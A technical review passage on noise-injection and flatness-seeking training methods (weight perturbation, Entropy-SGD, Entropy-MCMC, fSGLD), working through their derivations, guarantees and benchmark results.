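SGLD adds its noise to the update, so every kick stays in the weights, and the kicks build up into a random walk that samples exp(−βL). One can instead compute the gradient at θ + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² for each weight, and apply it to θ itself, as Leblanc and colleagues did. On average this follows the slope of a smoothed loss, the mean of L(θ + ξ) over all draws of ξ. For small σ, three lines show how the smoothed loss differs from L:

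L(θ + ξ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

E[ξᵢ] = 0, and E[ξᵢξⱼ] is σ² if i = j and 0 otherwise

E[L(θ + ξ)] ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

The linear term averages to zero, and only the diagonal of the Hessian H contributes to the quadratic term, giving its trace. For L = hθ²/2 the result is exact, because the average of h(θ + ξ)²/2 is hθ²/2 + hσ²/2. The extra term is the same at every θ, so it does not move the minimum of a perfectly quadratic bowl. It matters where the curvature changes from place to place, or when a sampler divides its time between basins. For two equally deep wells with curvatures of 1 and 100, σ = 0.1 raises the wide well by 0.005 and the narrow one by 0.5. The odds in favour of the wide well then rise from 10:1 to about 16:1.

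The formula fails when σ is larger than the features of the landscape. For the basin with a tiny dimple, 0.1 deep and with a curvature of 10,000, it gives a penalty of 12.5 at σ = 0.05. Smoothing actually raises the loss at the bottom of the dimple by only about 0.1, because nearly every perturbation lands outside the dimple.

A lower trace also need not mean a different model. For the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the smoothed loss is exactly

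½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + (σ²/2)(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴/2

The middle term is ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards the balanced point (1, 1). The trace falls, but the network's predictions hardly change.

Noise on the update can have the same effect if it does not accumulate. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, studied gradient descent with noise that is negatively correlated from one step to the next. Suppose each step adds a new kick and removes the previous one:

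θ ← θ − a∇L(θ) + ξ_new − ξ_old

where a is the learning rate. Writing φ for the weights without their current kick turns this into φ ← φ − a∇L(φ + ξ), which is gradient descent with perturbed weights. Orvieto and colleagues report that such noise moves the weights to wider minima and generalises significantly better than independent noise. In their analysis, gradient descent with independent noise stays stuck in worse regions or diverges.

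### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, started from the Hessians of trained networks. In a network with 47,658 weights trained on MNIST, about 94 per cent of the eigenvalues were smaller than 0.0001 in size, while the largest was almost 40. They took this as a sign that good solutions lie in wide valleys and designed an objective, the local entropy, that rewards such valleys:

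F(θ) = log ∫ exp(−βL(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²) dθ′

The integral adds up the Gibbs density over weights θ′ near θ, and γ sets the size of this neighbourhood, roughly 1/√γ in each direction. Apart from a constant factor, exp(F) is the Gibbs density blurred by a Gaussian of variance 1/γ. Its value at θ reflects the probability mass around θ, not just the density at θ, so an optimiser that climbs F can respond to width without having to mix between basins.

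Local entropy averages exp(−βL) over a point's neighbours, while the smoothed loss averages L. Suppose half the neighbours have βL = 0 and the other half have βL = 10. The smoothed value of βL is 5, but the local entropy is only log 2, or 0.69, lower than if every neighbour had βL = 0, because the high-loss neighbours add almost nothing to the average. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that smoothing can also create a false minimum between two sharp valleys.

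For a quadratic basin in one dimension, the local entropy F at the bottom equals −βL₀ − ½ log(h + γ) plus a constant, where L₀ is the loss there and h is the curvature of βL. With curvatures of 1 and 100 and γ = 1, the curvature term favors the wide well by 1.96, compared with log 10, or 2.30, under the full Gibbs mass. At γ = 100 the advantage is only 0.34. Local entropy thus never gives a wide well a larger advantage than posterior sampling does at the same temperature.

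The gradient of F needs no second derivatives. Only the penalty depends on θ, so differentiating the integral gives

∇F(θ) = γ(⟨θ′⟩ − θ)

where ⟨θ′⟩ is the average of θ′ under the distribution inside the integral. Entropy-SGD estimates it with a short SGLD run inside each training step:

1. Start a copy θ′ at the current weights θ.
2. Take 5 to 20 SGLD steps with θ′, with an extra pull back towards θ.
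3. Keep a running average μ of θ′ that favours the latest steps.
4. Move θ towards μ.

The inner loop is almost the same as the tethered sampler used to estimate the local learning coefficient. During training on images, Chaudhari and colleagues also raised γ gradually, which shrinks the neighbourhood. The epoch counts in the table include every inner gradient step. Perplexity measures how uncertain a text model is about the next word or character, so lower is better.

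| Task | Entropy-SGD | SGD or Adam | Epochs, Entropy-SGD | Epochs, SGD or Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (% error) | 1.37 | 1.39 | 120 | 66 |
| MNIST, convolutional (% error) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (% error) | 7.81 | 7.71 | 160 | 180 |
| Penn Treebank, words (perplexity) | 77.66 | 78.6 | 25 | 55 |
| *War and Peace*, characters (perplexity) | 1.217 | 1.226 | 25 | 40 |

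Entropy-SGD tied with the baselines on images. On text, it was slightly better and took about half as many epochs. Its training loss was also lower in every experiment, so its gains look more like faster optimisation than better generalisation at the same training loss.

The inner sampler also ran at a very low temperature. Chaudhari and colleagues multiplied its noise by a factor between 0.0001 and 0.001, which corresponds to a β between 2 million and 200 million. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the smaller factor gives a temperature of 0.00025. At such low temperatures, the average ⟨θ′⟩ is close to the lowest point within reach of θ, and F/β depends on the depth of that point and its distance from θ, and hardly at all on width.

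### A bound that loses its guarantee

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) showed in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* that maximising the local entropy F(θ) is equivalent to choosing the centre of a Gaussian prior ν to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The part of the bound that training can change is βE[L] + KL(ρ‖ν), and its smallest value over ρ is −ln Z. When ν is centred at θ, ln Z equals F(θ) up to a constant.

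A PAC-Bayes bound holds only if ν is chosen without looking at the data. Entropy-SGD uses the data to choose ν, so the bound does not apply to it. Dziugaite and Roy tested whether this matters by training on random labels. With Chaudhari and colleagues' noise settings, Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on these labels, as SGD does. On a two-class version of MNIST, it overfitted random labels at a noise factor of 0.005 (temperature 0.75) or below, but performed well on both true and random labels at 0.01 (temperature 3).

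Dziugaite and Roy's remedy, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to the outer updates too, so that no single training example can influence θ much. A small convolutional network trained this way had about 2 per cent test error, with an upper bound of roughly 3 per cent, and did not overfit random labels even after thousands of epochs. The bound assumes that the sampler had converged, which nobody could verify. Plain SGLD with the same limit on each example's influence had about 3 percentage points more error on both training and test data. This is good evidence that rewarding width can help when the noise is strong, although the task was easy. The noise also reduced accuracy, and Dziugaite and Roy put the test errors at 5 to 10 times those of the best MNIST networks.

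### Entropy-MCMC and its second set of weights

*Entropy-MCMC* removes the inner loop by giving the sampler a second set of weights, θₐ, tied to the first by a spring. The two sets have the joint density

exp(−U(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θₐ‖²)

up to a constant, and SGLD updates both at once. The gradient for θ is ∇U(θ) + γ(θ − θₐ), and the gradient for θₐ is γ(θₐ − θ), which takes almost no work to compute. Each step therefore takes about as long as a step of SGLD but needs twice the memory for weights.

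Li and Zhang prove that θ alone still follows the ordinary posterior, because integrating over θₐ leaves only a constant. They also say that θₐ follows a smoothed posterior without sharp modes, which draws θ towards flat ones. This second claim does not hold in the long run, because at equilibrium θₐ is a posterior draw plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ, so it spends nearly the same share of its time around each mode as θ does.

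Li and Zhang's own two-mode example shows this. Each mode holds half the probability, and blurring with their variance of 0.5 raises the variance of the narrow mode from 0.5 to 1 and that of the wide one from 1 to 1.5. Each mode still holds half afterward, and the narrow peak is still 1.5 times as high as the wide one, down from 2 times. Li and Zhang report a long run in which θ visited both modes while θₐ stayed in the flat one. An equilibrium sampler could not do that, because the modes are 4.5 apart and the spring keeps θₐ within about 0.7 of θ in each coordinate. The preference for flat modes in their experiments is therefore an effect of short runs, and they expect θ to sample the whole posterior eventually.

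An effect in short runs can still be useful, because all runs on real networks are short. Entropy-MCMC beat plain SGLD by 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Temperature mattered far more. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.0001 raised Entropy-MCMC's accuracy from 81.93 to 95.06 per cent. Entropy-MCMC was about a point worse than SGLD at T = 1, and at lower temperatures it led by at most 0.35 points.

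Li and Zhang also prove that their sampler converges about as fast as SGLD, but only for bowl-shaped losses with one mode. The proof contains an error: it takes the curvatures of the joint density from a row-reduced matrix, and row reduction changes eigenvalues. For U = θ²/2 and γ = 1, the curvatures are 0.38 and 2.62, but the lemma gives 1 for both. The result still holds if the constants are corrected by factors of up to 2.6.

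### fSGLD

Bruno and colleagues combine both kinds of noise in flatness-aware SGLD (fSGLD), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. One update is

θ ← θ − a ĝ(θ + ξ) + √(2a/β) z

Here ĝ is the minibatch gradient of the mean loss, ξ is a fresh perturbation with variance σ² per weight, and z is a standard Gaussian draw. The update is plain SGLD run on the smoothed loss, so it approximately samples

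exp(−β[L + (σ²/2) tr(H)])

The strength of the perturbation follows from the inverse temperature:

σ = β^(−(1+η)/4)

In this formula, η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Bruno and colleagues set it to 0.1, which gives σ = 0.0063 at β = 10⁸.

The coupling controls the part of the smoothed loss that the trace formula leaves out. For L = θ⁴, the smoothed loss is θ⁴ + 6σ²θ² + 3σ⁴. The trace penalty accounts for the middle term, and 3σ⁴ is the remainder. In general Bruno and colleagues assume that the remainder is at most of order σ⁴d² for d weights. The target multiplies everything by β, so the coupling gives

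- a trace penalty of ½β^((1−η)/2) tr(H), which grows with β because η is below 1
- a remainder of order β^(−η)d², which shrinks with β because η is above 0

With a fixed σ, the remainder would grow in proportion to β and could distort the distribution in unpredictable ways.

The trace penalty favors wide minima much more strongly than SGLD does on its own. Suppose two minima in 1,000 dimensions have mean-loss curvatures of 1 and 1.1 in every direction. At β = 10⁸, plain SGLD favors the wider minimum only if its mean loss is less than 0.0000005 above the other's. With the trace penalty, this margin is 0.002, about 4,000 times as large.

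Bruno and colleagues prove that after k steps the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the weights and the flatness-aware target is at most

D₁ exp(−cak/2) + (D₂ + D₃)√a + D

apart from a factor for the starting point. The first term is the remaining influence of the start, which fades at a rate c. The second is the error from finite steps, and √a matches the best known rate for SGLD under similar assumptions. The last, D, covers the difference between the smoothed loss and the trace formula.

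The constants make the guarantee useless for real networks. D₁ and D₃ are exponential in β, in d and in products of the two. With η = 0.1 and a million weights, one term in the exponent, d²β^(−η), is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ at β = 10⁸. Bruno and colleagues attribute such constants to standard SGLD proof techniques. The term D contains β^(−η/4)√d, which for the same η and d falls below 1 only when β exceeds 10¹²⁰, and σ would then be 10⁻³³. The theorem also needs a loss with four continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks do not have.

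### What fSGLD gained

The main alternative is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which updates the weights using the gradient at approximately the highest-loss point in a small neighbourhood around them, and so computes two gradients per step. Its variant ASAM adapts the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights, which answers the rescaling objection.

Bruno and colleagues first ran fSGLD and ASAM on the image classification tests of Li and Zhang. On CIFAR-10, fSGLD had an NLL of 0.144, against 0.150 for ASAM, the best competitor. On CIFAR-100, fSGLD had 0.810 and ASAM 0.814. ASAM's runs had a standard deviation of 0.008 on both datasets, so fSGLD has a small lead on CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 result is a tie. fSGLD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.53 per cent, below Entropy-MCMC's 79.16 and slightly below plain SGLD's.

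In these runs, Bruno and colleagues fixed σ at 0.001 instead of setting it with the coupling formula, and took the temperature from the Entropy-MCMC code. Under the formula, with η = 0.1, that σ would match a β of about 8 × 10¹⁰, or T = 0.0000006. The good NLL is therefore evidence for perturbing the weights, but it doesn't test the formula.

The second set of tests used datasets with wrong labels, and this time the formula set σ. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain real mistakes by human labellers, and WebVision contains photographs collected and labelled automatically from the web. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five runs of ResNet-34.

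| Method | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | WebVision | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.31 | 58.47 | 71.87 | 22.0 |
| SAM | 91.53 | 59.18 | 73.49 | 41.3 |
| ASAM | 91.73 | 60.79 | 73.46 | 41.4 |
| fSGLD | 91.37 | 61.51 | 73.95 | 23.7 |

The fSGLD networks were 2 to 3 points more accurate than the SGD ones and about as accurate as the ASAM ones, and fSGLD took just over half as long as ASAM. SAM was about as accurate as fSGLD on CIFAR-10N and WebVision but 2.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100N, a gap several times the spread between runs. Results with ResNet-50 were broadly similar. When Bruno and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100N, fSGLD reached 75.67 per cent, compared with 74.86 for ASAM and 71.80 for SGD.

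To test the coupling, they trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10N with β = 10⁸ and varied σ. Accuracy was highest when the implied η lay between 0 and 1 (σ between 0.0001 and 0.01), which supports that range. But accuracy was also stable over a broad part of the range, even though the trace penalty is proportional to σ² and so varies by a factor of 10,000 across it. If the penalty caused most of the gain, accuracy should have depended more strongly on σ.

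### One perturbation per example

fSGLD draws one perturbation for the whole minibatch, so all the examples share the same error, and averaging over them does not reduce it. Separate perturbations would seem to need a separate copy of the network for each example. Leblanc and colleagues avoid this in their June 2026 study. If a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every entry of W adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²‖x‖² to each output. It is enough to add that noise to the outputs, separately for each example.

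Noise improved the small CIFAR-100 network by 7.4 points. A shared perturbation accounted for about 4.8 of those points, and separate perturbations added the rest. Drawing more perturbations per example did not help. Test error was 61.9 per cent with one draw, 62.3 with eight and 62.6 with 128. More complicated shapes of noise had also added little, so a single draw of equal strength in every direction captures nearly all of the benefit.

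The strength of the noise mattered more. With separate perturbations, the error was 69.1 per cent at σ = 0.00125, 62.4 at 0.02 and 67.6 at 0.08. With a shared perturbation, σ = 0.08 gave 72.1 per cent, worse than the 69.9 without noise. The best σ was several times larger than the 0.0063 that the coupling gives at β = 10⁸. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but a formula that depends only on β is unlikely to give the best σ for every network.

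### Was SGLD's own preference too weak, or the wrong one?

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. In the example with 1,000 weights, plain SGLD would need β of about 24,000 for the same difference in curvature to offset a 0.002 difference in mean loss. Each draw would then lie about 0.02 above the bottom of its basin, ten times that difference in loss. fSGLD has the same preference at β = 10⁸, where a draw lies only 0.000005 above the bottom. Weight perturbation therefore gives a strong preference for width without the poor fit of a hot sampler, and SGLD at the temperatures people use has hardly any such preference to test.

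The preference also differs in that it follows the trace of the Hessian instead of the determinant. It may help for reasons that have little to do with probability mass. A network probably needs precise weights to fit a wrong label, and perturbations destroy that precision. fSGLD's clearest gains over SGD were on datasets with wrong labels, which fits this explanation. Bruno and colleagues did not run plain SGLD in those accuracy comparisons, so their results don't show how much of the gain plain SGLD would also have achieved.

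The results also don't show that fSGLD needs to be a sampler. With a learning rate of 0.1, β = 10⁸ and minibatches of 128, minibatch noise in a direction of curvature 1 has about 40,000 times the variance of the injected noise. At these settings fSGLD is nearly the same as SGD with perturbed weights, and Bruno and colleagues report no run that keeps the perturbations but removes the injected noise. Leblanc and colleagues injected no Langevin noise, and their network still improved by more than seven points.
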